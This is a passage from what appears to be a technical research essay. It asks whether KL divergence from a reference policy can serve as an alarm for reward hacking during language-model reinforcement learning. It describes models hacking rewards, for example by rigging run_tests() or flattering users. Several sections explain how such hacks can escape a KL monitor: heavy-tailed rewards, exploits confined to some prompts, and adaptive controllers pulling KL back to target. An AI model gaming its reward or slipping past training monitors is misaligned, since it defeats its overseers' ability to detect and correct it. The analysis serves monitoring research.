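| 0.02 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0012 |
| 0.10 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.0026 |
| 0.29 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.076 | 0.0053 |
| 0.50 | 46 | 1.61 | 0.115 | 0.0025 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 2.09 | 0.120 | 0.0000 |
| 0.90 | 68 | 3.82 | 0.061 | −0.0040 |
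| 1 (limit) | – | 4.61 | 0 | 0 |

KL barely rises at first. It has increased by only 0.004 nats when the exploit has doubled from 1% to 2% of responses, and by 0.04 nats when the exploit reaches 5%. Nearly two thirds of the total increase comes after the exploit has reached half of all responses.

The case for watching acceleration is clearer when the exploit starts in a run that is already drifting. Suppose an exploit starts to spread at step 200 of the run from the earlier example, where drift alone gives a KL of 0.0001 t². If the drift is the same in exploiting responses and in the rest, the KL from drift and the KL from the exploit add up. By the time 5% of responses exploit, drift alone has brought the KL to about 4.7 nats, and nobody would notice the 0.04 that the exploit adds. The exploit raises the growth rate by a little under a fifth, from 0.043 to 0.051, but it raises the acceleration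 sevenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0014. Real logs are noisy, and noise hurts estimates of acceleration most, so an alarm can't get the full benefit of this difference.

### Early or late

At r = 0.1, the acceleration of KL peaks 37 steps after the exploit reaches 1% of responses. The peak is 20 steps late if hacking begins at 5%, and a few steps late if it begins at 16% to 24%, as the gap thresholds in CHERRL imply. By the t50 definition, it is 9 steps early. The same curve can therefore support either the claim that KL warns of hacking or the claim that it lags behind, depending on the definition used. The growth rate peaks 4 steps after t50, so it is late by all of these definitions.

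An alarm need not wait for the acceleration to peak. At 5% the acceleration is already about a fifth of its maximum, and a sensitive threshold might catch it. In this model, KL can respond before the exploit becomes dominant, but only after the policy has found it and begun to use it more often.

Nine steps is also much less than the 30 to 100 steps of warning that Verma reports for failed runs in general. A slower exploit would leave more time, since the lead is inversely proportional to r. But the acceleration is proportional to r², so a slow exploit is also much harder for the alarm to detect. In CHERRL's rigid-format run, the log-odds rose by only about 0.005 per step between 20% and 25% prevalence. At that rate, the acceleration would peak about 180 steps before t50, but at only about 0.00001 nats per step², some 15 times smaller than the drift's own acceleration in the example.

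### Does the pace stay constant?

Only some recorded runs support a constant pace. For the HealthBench phrases with a bonus of 1.0, the same calculation gives 0.089 and then 0.090 per step, which is again nearly constant. With a bonus of 0.3, the pace falls from 0.082 to 0.048. In the rigid-format run, it roughly halves between 20% and 30% prevalence. These prevalences cover only responses with near-perfect proxy rewards, so they may overstate the share among all responses.

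The assumption holds less well for rare exploits. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. Prime Intellect measured how long each word took to appear in half of the responses. The last column below gives the average rise in log-odds implied by these measurements.

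| Word | Share of responses before training | Steps to 50% | Average pace of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

Words that started above 1% spread at about the same pace, and rarer words spread more slowly. Each training step used 128 responses, so at first about four batches in five contained no "Tuesday" for training to reinforce. The starting shares are rough, though. Those of the three rarest words match 1, 2 and 3 occurrences in 640 responses, so one more "Tuesday" would have doubled its share.

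Theory also predicts a slow start. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for GRPO with two kinds of response, only one of which earns the reward. The equation leaves out KL penalties and PPO's limits on updates. In this model, the log-odds change at a rate proportional to √( p(1 − p) ), about five times slower when p is 1% than when it is 50%.

Putting this pace into the two-way model moves the peak of the growth rate from 60% to 57% and the peak of the acceleration from 29% to 33%. The order of events stays the same. However, an exploit growing from 1% to 50% at a constant pace spends about half the time below 10%, where it contributes little KL. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, it spends 73% of the time there and then spreads quickly, which leaves an engineer less time to act on the alarm.

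### An exploit that starts at one in a million

The rarer an exploit is under the reference policy, the more KL it adds as it spreads. With p0 = 0.000001, an exploit in 5% of responses adds 0.49 nats, about 12 times as much as the common exploit. It adds 1.06 nats at 10%, 6.21 at 50% and 13.82 at 100%. At a constant pace, KL's growth rate would peak when the exploit is in 54% of responses and its acceleration at 24%, a little earlier than for the common exploit.

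The model is least plausible at the start of this case. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva usually sampled 256 responses per training step. At that rate, an exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 3,900 steps, which is far longer than most runs last. To appear sooner, it would need luck or some other change in the policy that made it more likely. Similar rarity may explain the two CHERRL runs without hacking, where Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the planted features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available. If a rare exploit does start to spread, the KL curve should show it clearly.

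A rare exploit may also change other parts of the response, which adds to KL beyond the two-way figure. When "Tuesday" spread through the forest stories, the share of responses containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and eight other tracked words shifted by more than 5 points. Prime Intellect suggests that the model was writing a different kind of story to make room for the word. "Copper", which fits easily into a forest story as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, caused almost no such shifts.

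### A legitimate skill can produce the same curve

Suppose the reference policy checks its answer to an equation in 1% of its responses, by substituting the answer back into the equation. Training rewards this habit because it catches mistakes, and the habit spreads until nearly every response includes it. If p is the share of responses that check their answers, every number in the two-way model is the same as for the exploit, including the peak in acceleration at 29%, because KL depends only on the probabilities of the policy and the reference, not on whether a response is good.

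The most serious conceptual objection to the alarm is that KL can grow in the same way whether or not the policy is hacking, and the problem isn't limited to KL. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version for training in which a program, the verifier, accepts or rejects each response. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. It compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are hacks. Because training uses only the verifier's verdicts, the responses, rewards, gradients and policy have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any KL curve computed from them. Any monitor that relies on this record alone therefore sounds the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

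The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible verifier error, but hacks may still differ, on average, from legitimate skills in the tasks that people actually train on. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, reported in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed substantially more in hacking runs than in clean ones. Like KL, these directions contain no information about the true reward. KL acceleration could also be associated with hacking, but only recorded runs can show whether it is.

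Supporters of the alarm can also reply that it only needs to prompt an engineer to inspect some responses. A person who reads a program and sees a rigged run_tests() knows it is wrong, whatever the verifier decided. That knowledge comes from outside the training record, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Moya and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which they audit some accepted responses for correctness and use the results to correct the training.

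The earlier the alarm goes off, the more responses the engineer must read to find the exploit. If the exploit appears in 29% of responses, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly contain an example. If it appears in 5%, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it, and the engineer needs about 60 responses to reduce that chance to below 5%. The engineer also has to recognise the exploit. Overwritten tests are easy to spot, but a slightly warmer closing sentence could look like ordinary politeness unless the engineer compares it with responses from before the acceleration.

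A false alarm costs much less if it only triggers an inspection, but cheap inspections also weaken the case for an alarm. The detection agent in CHERRL cost about $0.05 per run, averaged over four runs. At that price, an engineer could ignore KL and run such an agent at regular intervals. These inspections would also catch exploits that leave the KL curve flat. The alarm is worth having only if it finds exploits sooner than regular inspections that cost the same.

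## Reward hacking that barely moves KL

In the two-way exploit model, the reference policy rarely produces the exploit, which then spreads to every prompt, so KL has to rise by several nats. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for the alarm similarly assume that exploiting the reward moves the policy far from the reference, and that this shift is large compared with ordinary drift. Both premises can fail if a few responses earn most of the extra reward, if the reference already uses the exploit, or if the exploit works on only some prompts.

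### A few responses with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL from the reference policy shrinks towards zero. The result requires the reward to be heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that for every positive a, the probability of a reward above t exceeds e^(−at) for large enough t.

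The proof moves a little probability onto the responses with the highest rewards:

1. Pick a threshold t, and let q be the probability that a response from the reference scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses from q to c/t, where c is the desired gain in reward. Scale down all other responses to make room, and keep the relative probabilities within each group.
3. Each response above the threshold is worth more than t, so the mean reward rises by at least about (c/t) · t = c.
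4. The KL is (c/t) · ln( (c/t)/q ) plus a term for the other responses, which vanishes as t grows. The first term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/q).
5. Because the tail is heavy, ln(1/q) is eventually smaller than at, so the first term is smaller than ac. Since a can be as small as one likes, the KL goes to zero while the gain stays at c.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². The reference then scores above 1,000,000 once in a trillion responses. Moving 0.1% of the probability to those responses raises the mean reward by at least about 1,000, and

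KL = 0.001 · ln( 0.001/10⁻¹² ) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

A higher threshold gives the same gain for less KL:

| Threshold t | Reference's probability above t | Policy's probability above t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 1.52 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the policy in the third row would have a KL of about 1,000 nats. Raising the threshold wouldn't lower the KL, because ln(1/q) would grow as fast as c/t fell. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is light-tailed like this, a limit on KL also limits the gain in that reward. So if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL has almost the same true reward as the reference, however high its proxy reward.

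A KL alarm would miss this kind of hacking, and so would most of the onset rules from the previous section, because 999 responses in 1,000 are unchanged. An engineer who read 20 random responses would have a 2% chance of seeing the exploit. The reward log would be much more useful, because the mean would jump by 1,000 or more and nearly all of the increase would come from a few responses.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the third row, the policy would have to find responses that the reference policy produces once in a trillion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think that a run with a KL penalty is more likely to end with both reward and KL growing large. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed level. In those runs, the policy could keep raising the proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, and offset the extra KL by letting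 the quality of its other responses fall. They argue this informally, without an experiment. If they are right, the KL curve could stay flat while the true reward declined.

### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were as well, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

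Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, since an alarm would go off long before the exploit raised mean reward noticeably.

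These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for ordinary responses scored by these two models. They can't rule it out, because 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about rewards that occur once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error in the reward is light-tailed.

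Light tails don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the error depends on quality, so the responses that the proxy overrates tend to be bad. They also say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy tails.

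A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If passing the tests earns one point and failing earns none, changing 0.1% of responses can raise the mean reward by at most 0.001. A policy that gains much more than this from an exploit must use it in many more responses.

### How far the hacking rate can move

Moya and colleagues give a limit that holds for any reward. If p0 is the reference's probability of hacking and p is the policy's, Pinsker's inequality gives

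|p − p0| ≤ √( KL/2 ).

At a KL of 0.02 nats per response, the hacking rate can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points, and a change of 50 points requires at least 0.5 nats. If the exploit starts out rare, a change that large requires much more than this minimum. The two-way formula gives 1.61 nats for an exploit that goes from 1% to 50% of responses, but 0.53 nats for one that goes from 30% to 80%.

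That second exploit would be hard to see in the KL level of a run that had already drifted by 4 nats, but easier to see in the growth rate. If the log-odds of the exploit rose by 0.1 per step, as in the earlier example, the change would take about 22 steps and add 0.024 nats per step on average. Drift alone added 0.040 nats per step at step 200, so the growth rate would still rise by more than half, even though a common exploit gives a weaker signal.

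The inequality limits the size of the change but not its direction. As Moya and colleagues point out, a small KL implies little hacking only if the reference seldom hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example in which training had pushed hacks below their share among the reference's accepted answers. Raising the KL penalty coefficient to 0.3 moved the model closer to the reference, which restored that share and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

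The reference may also assign some probability to behaviour that the people it learned from would never show. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised reference that imitates trusted people by weighting every computable hypothesis about how they behave. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight, so simpler hypotheses get more. One hypothesis is that the people will act normally until some unprecedented event and then maximise the reward. No past behaviour can count against this hypothesis, because the event has never happened.

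If this hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than an ordinary one, the reference must give it a relative weight of at least 2⁻²⁰. A policy that behaves this way has a KL of at most 20 · ln 2 = 13.9 nats, summed over everything it does after the event. An alarm would easily detect 13.9 nats in a single response, but spread over 10,000 actions, that total averages only 0.0014 nats per action.

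Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. They trained a language model with Mixtral 8x7B as the reference, and the policy exploited the reference's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

### What χ² divergence registers

KL is insensitive to these extreme cases because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, that response contributes ln 1,000 = 6.9 to the average. χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself over the policy's responses and subtracts one, so the same response contributes 1,000. In the catastrophic Goodhart table, χ² is about 1,000,000 in every row, while KL falls from 1.52 nats to almost nothing.

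Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to guarantee a minimum true reward. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A state is the situation in which the policy acts, such as the traffic on a road. If gains over the reference are measured in standard deviations under the reference, then

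true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ],

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action.

The proof subtracts r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy, which leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. This part has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can differ between the two policies by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

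Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 · 2)/0.8 = 0.375. With a χ² of 9, the bound is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The bound also requires finite reward variance, which the 1/t² example lacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL with χ² and compare the states that the trained and reference policies reach. The usual penalty compares only the policies' actions in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy counted the cost of insulin, so a policy gave slightly less of it than the reference at each step. Its actions looked similar to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs.

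Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states for a chatbot that writes a single response, but the difference matters for agents that act over many steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments with different penalties. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the hacking policy blocked a motorway on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. In the language-model task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient in each case; higher is better.

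| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | KL over visited states and actions | χ² over visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
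| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The results support comparing visited states more strongly than they support replacing KL with χ². In glucose control, using KL to compare visited states improved the true reward from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to χ² then added only 1.3. In the language-model task, χ² beat KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. χ² was clearly better for the tomato-watering robot and tended to work over a wider range of coefficients. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also recommends χ², in combination with KL, for methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences.

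These experiments used χ² as a penalty, but it would be noisy as an online alarm. In the third row of the catastrophic Goodhart table, more than three quarters of batches of 256 responses would contain no exploit, and the χ² estimate from those batches would be negligible. A single exploit would push the estimate to about 4 million.

### Averages that dilute a local exploit

An exploit may work on only some training prompts, perhaps because only some coding problems have tests that a program can overwrite. Suppose it spreads to every response on 5% of prompts and adds 4.6 nats to each. If the policy doesn't change on the other prompts, average KL rises by only 0.05 · 4.6 = 0.23 nats per response. With 400-token responses, a log of KL per token would show an increase of about 0.0006 nats.

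The exploit's contributions to the growth rate and acceleration of KL shrink by the same factor of 20. In the earlier example, the acceleration increased sevenfold by the time 5% of responses used the exploit. If the exploit works on only 5% of prompts, the acceleration increases by less than a third at the same stage. Even at its peak, the acceleration would be only slightly more than twice what drift alone produces. An engineer can avoid this dilution by logging KL separately for each type of task, if the exploit stays within one of the chosen types.

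Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that use tools. It tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute per-token log probability ratio between the policy and the reference. This percentile grew steadily for tokens written after a tool call but stayed stable or fell for text-only tokens. The mean KL over all tokens remained stable.

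For example, suppose a tenth of all tokens come after a tool call, and their KL rises from 0.010 to 0.030 nats while the KL of the other tokens falls from 0.010 to 0.008. The overall average barely changes, from 0.0100 to 0.0102.

Microsoft's report is about unstable training, which it distinguishes from reward hacking. It suggests that reward hacking is a more likely cause of late failures when tool outputs are tightly constrained, yet constraining them suppressed the growing tails. The published experiments, which were deliberately small, are good evidence that a large local change can occur while the mean stays stable, but they don't show that growing tails indicate hacking.

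### Cheap features and improbable text

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the April 2026 survey that objected to KL as a monitor, gives a sycophantic tone as an example of an exploit that barely changes KL, but this is true only in some cases.

If 20% of the reference model's responses already flatter the user, a policy that flatters in every response has a KL of at least ln 5 = 1.6 nats, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. If only 0.1% of the reference's responses do, the minimum is 6.9 nats. A feature that is rare under the reference can add little to KL only if it is also rare under the policy, or if the logged value is an average over many prompts or tokens.

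The survey supports its claim with results showing severe overoptimisation under strict KL constraints. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, KL penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 left about as much reward hacking as no penalty, according to a stronger judge. But a hack that survives a KL penalty may still raise KL enough for an engineer to notice, so these results are stronger evidence against the penalty than against the alarm.

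Some exploits consist of text that the reference model would almost never write, and these can raise KL by a large amount. Lambert describes over-optimised models as producing nonsensical text. The tokens in the string that Kwa and colleagues found had an average log-probability of about −10 under the reference model, so producing that string in even 1% of responses would add more than 13 nats to the average KL.

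A fluent exploit adds much less divergence. Once a program has begun to define its own run_tests() function, the reference may assign high probability to the rest of the definition, so most of the divergence comes from the few tokens that begin it. The total then depends mainly on how often the reference begins such a definition. An engineer who suspects a particular exploit can estimate its frequency before training by sampling from the reference. If the exploit never appears in 1,000 responses, its probability is probably below 0.3%, and using it in every response would add at least 5.8 nats to each one.

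## How KL penalties and adaptive controllers reshape the curve

An exploit that would otherwise add several nats to KL may add much less if training penalizes KL. The logged KL still measures how far the policy has moved, but the penalty changes how far and how fast it moves. The same exploit can therefore produce very different KL curves in different runs, which complicates premise 4 of the argument for the alarm.

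### A fixed penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Their policy maximised a modified reward,

R = r − β ln( π/π_ref ),

where r is the reward model's score and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the response. On average over the policy's responses, the second term equals β times the KL level.

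The policy with the highest average R is

π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z, then substitute it into R and take the average:

average R = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π = π*.

In the two-way exploit model, suppose the reference uses the exploit in 1% of responses and the exploit earns one point more than anything else. The formula then raises the log-odds of the exploit by 1/β:

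| β | Share of responses that exploit at the optimum | KL level (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

With β = 0.2, by the end of a long run the policy hacks in 60% of its responses while KL stays flat at about 2.1 nats. A KL growth rate of zero therefore does not rule out a policy that hacks most of the time.

The exploit reaches half of all responses when β is 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. An exploit that starts at one in a million reaches half when β is 0.07. Setting β to 0.1 would hold the rarer exploit to about 2% of responses but would barely limit the more common one.

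The penalty also slows KL growth before the policy reaches the optimum. With the penalty included, the exploit's advantage is 1 − β(z − z0), where z is the exploit's log-odds and z0 is their starting value. Suppose the log-odds grow in proportion to this advantage, starting at 0.1 per step. With β = 0.2, the exploit takes 126 steps to spread from 1% to 50% of responses, compared with 46 steps without a penalty. The growth rate of KL peaks at 0.020 nats per step instead of 0.120, and its acceleration peaks at 0.0005 instead of 0.0053. An alarm tuned on runs without a penalty could easily miss such an exploit.

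The penalty also slows ordinary drift. If the reward pushes the policy steadily in one direction, the penalty pushes back in proportion to the distance covered, and d = √KL approaches a ceiling exponentially. The growth rate of KL peaks when d is halfway to its ceiling and KL is at a quarter of its final level. After that, drift contributes a negative acceleration, so a late exploit may stand out better than in a run without a penalty. Gao and colleagues saw KL level off this way in their penalised runs, although the penalty otherwise acted much like early stopping.

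Real runs may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward for one task and found that the policy was still significantly below it after 2 million training responses, though more training largely closed the gap. So KL can also keep rising for a long time under a constant β because the policy has not yet reached its optimum.

Their summarisation runs, with β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, show how much a policy can change despite a KL penalty. The models trained on the most human labels copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Human labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones, perhaps because copying was quick to check. Copying also kept the summaries accurate, so it wasn't purely an exploit. They judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before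 training.

### Correct answers and hacks that earn the same score

The two-way example assumes that the exploit gets a higher reward than everything else. When a program checks the answers, a correct answer and a successful hack usually get the same reward. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the penalised optimum as in the reference policy, for any β. *Wrong the Same Way* uses this result as a baseline for measuring whether training amplifies hacking.

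For example, suppose the reference solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. With a very small β, the optimal policy gives only accepted answers, of which 1 in 31 is a hack. On a harder problem, where the reference is correct 0.1% of the time and still hacks 1% of the time, 10 of every 11 answers are hacks. The KL is ln(1/0.31) = 1.2 nats on the first problem and ln(1/0.011) = 4.5 nats on the second. It depends only on how often the reference produces an accepted answer, so swapping the rates of correct answers and hacks on the second problem would leave its KL at 4.5 nats.

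In a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication, training without a penalty departed from this baseline in both directions. *Wrong the Same Way* reports the suppressed hacks described earlier, but also that GRPO increased the hacks' share of accepted answers by 66 percentage points on average when every problem accepted the same wrong answer. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference's mix of correct and hacked answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

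### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at different KL levels, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β after each batch. The targets were 6 nats per response for vivid descriptions and 10 for positive sentiment.

The controller first computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction:

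e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ).

It then updates the coefficient, with K = 0.1:

β ← β(1 + K·e).

β can change by at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% per update. Doubling it therefore takes at least ln 2/ln 1.02 ≈ 35 updates, and a tenfold increase takes at least 116. Because e is limited, the controller raises β no faster at a KL of 50 nats than at 12 when the target is 10.

Taking logarithms shows what β records:

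ln β_t ≈ ln β_0 + K · (sum of the errors so far).

The β curve adds up deviations from the KL target that are too small to see individually, though it contains no information that the full KL log lacks. If KL stays 2% above its target, β doubles in about 350 updates.

RL4LMs, an open-source library, uses the same constants as the original paper, but PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* replaces K with n/horizon, where n is the number of KL values collected since the last update and the engineer chooses the horizon. With a horizon of 10,000, K is 0.1 if n is 1,000. If n is 10, K is only 0.001, and β needs about 3,500 updates to double.

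This code also averages KL over tokens, so copying the 6-nat target would mean targeting 6 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token story continuations averaged about 0.25 nats per token at that target. KL would probably never reach 6 nats per token, so β would keep falling.

### Below the target

At the start of a run, KL is zero and the controller reduces β by 2% per update. A lower β relaxes the penalty and lets the model stray further from the reference, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*. The controller itself therefore makes KL grow faster.

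A simplified model shows by how much. Suppose rewards under the reference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, roughly as in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, who rescaled their reward model to have this spread. The penalised optimum then has a mean reward 1/β higher than the reference and a KL of

KL = 1/(2β²).

Halving β quadruples the optimal policy's KL, and lowering β by 2% raises it by about 4%. If β falls by 2% at each update and the policy stays at the optimum, KL grows by about 4% per update, and its growth rate, measured as the absolute increase per update, doubles every 17 updates.

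Suppose β starts at 1, the policy is at its optimum for that β, with a KL of 0.5 nats, and the controller's target is 6 nats. After 56 updates, the controller has lowered β to 0.32 and KL has risen to 4.8 nats. KL's growth rate has increased tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20 nats per update, although the policy has found no exploit. An alarm based on growth rate or acceleration would go off falsely.

A real policy lags behind its optimum, which would make KL accelerate later and less sharply. Coding mistakes can also make KL grow faster. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes an attempt to reproduce the original experiments, reported that in an informal test KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated when the code didn't apply the sampling temperature while calculating probabilities.

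### Near the target

Suppose the run in the example reaches a KL of 6 nats, with β at 0.29, and the policy then discovers an exploit. The exploit adds 2 points to the proxy reward without improving the true reward, and the reference policy uses it in 1% of responses, independently of their quality. If β stayed at 0.29, the optimal policy would use the exploit in 91% of its responses and have a KL of 9.9 nats.

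The controller raises β until KL returns to 6 nats, at β = 0.38, but the policy still uses the exploit in 67% of its responses. The exploit accounts for about 2.5 of the 6 nats, leaving 3.5 for everything else the policy has learned. The proxy reward has risen from 3.46 to 3.98 above the reference's mean, while the true reward has fallen from 3.46 to 2.66. Kwa and colleagues warned that this can happen in runs that hold KL at a fixed level.

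Very little of this needs to show in the KL log. The controller has to raise ln β by 0.27, which increases β by about 30%. If it does so over 50 updates, the errors must add up to 2.7, so KL has to average only about 5% above its target. In this example, KL would average 6.3 nats instead of 6, a difference that ordinary noise could easily hide. The two-way example showed that 50 updates is a realistic time for an exploit to spread, and the KL alarm would miss it.

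An increase in β is still ambiguous. A legitimate skill that spreads as fast as a hack and earns as much reward would raise β by the same amount. β may also rise slowly because the policy is catching up with its optimum, so an engineer would need to look for a rise that is fast compared with β's recent history.

### When an exploit outruns the controller

If the exploit spreads within a few updates, β hardly changes in that time. In the example, KL jumps from 6 to nearly 9.9 nats, and an alarm on its growth rate should go off. The controller then raises β by 2% per update. If the policy follows its optimum closely, KL falls to 7.2 nats after about 9 updates and is within 0.1 nats of the target after about 20.

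The exploit's share would have fallen only from 91% to 67%, but an engineer who looked at the log an hour later would see that KL had risen briefly and returned to normal, and might conclude that the run had recovered.

The correction can also disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that PPO with an adaptive controller began to lose reward midway through a run, and attributes the loss to the policy having moved so far from its starting point that the KL penalty dominated the reward. A falling reward after a jump in KL may therefore come from the controller rather than directly from a hack.

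Controllers don't always bring KL back to the target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20. It reports that KL values above that had been associated with repetitive reward hacking in previous experience, but gives no counts. This modestly supports watching the KL level even when a controller is supposed to keep it near a target.

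### Reading KL and β together

The table collects the values from the example. The product β·KL is the average penalty per response, in units of reward.

| Stage of the run | β | KL (nats) | β·KL | β·√KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Below target, 56 updates later | 0.32 | 4.8 | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| At target, no exploit | 0.29 | 6.0 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Fast exploit, before β responds | 0.29 | 9.9 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
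| Back at target, 67% exploiting | 0.38 | 6.0 | 2.26 | 0.92 |

When KL is below the controller's target, neither KL nor β is a good alarm by itself. The controller lowers β by a fixed 2% per update, which makes KL accelerate. The product β·KL grows less than KL does, but it still triples before any exploit appears. In this model, multiplying β by √KL instead removes the controller's effect completely, because KL is proportional to 1/β² when the policy is at its optimum.

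When KL is near its target, β is the quantity to monitor. KL is almost constant there, so the product of β and KL rises and falls with β and provides no additional information.

During a fast exploit, KL gives the earliest signal, but that signal disappears within about 20 updates. The product of KL and the penalty coefficient stays about 30% higher than before the exploit, even after KL has returned to its target, so an engineer who missed the brief rise in KL could still detect the exploit from the product.

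β·√KL stays constant as β changes when rewards are normally distributed and the policy keeps up with its optimum. In a real run, it would rise while the policy was catching up. It is best to treat β·√KL as a rough correction for a changing β and compare it with clean runs that use the same controller.

Any feedback controller can mask changes in the process it regulates. Someone who watches only the temperature of a heated room may not notice an open window, because the thermostat turns up the heating, but the rise in fuel consumption shows that something has changed. For the same reason, a log from a run with a controller should always include β.

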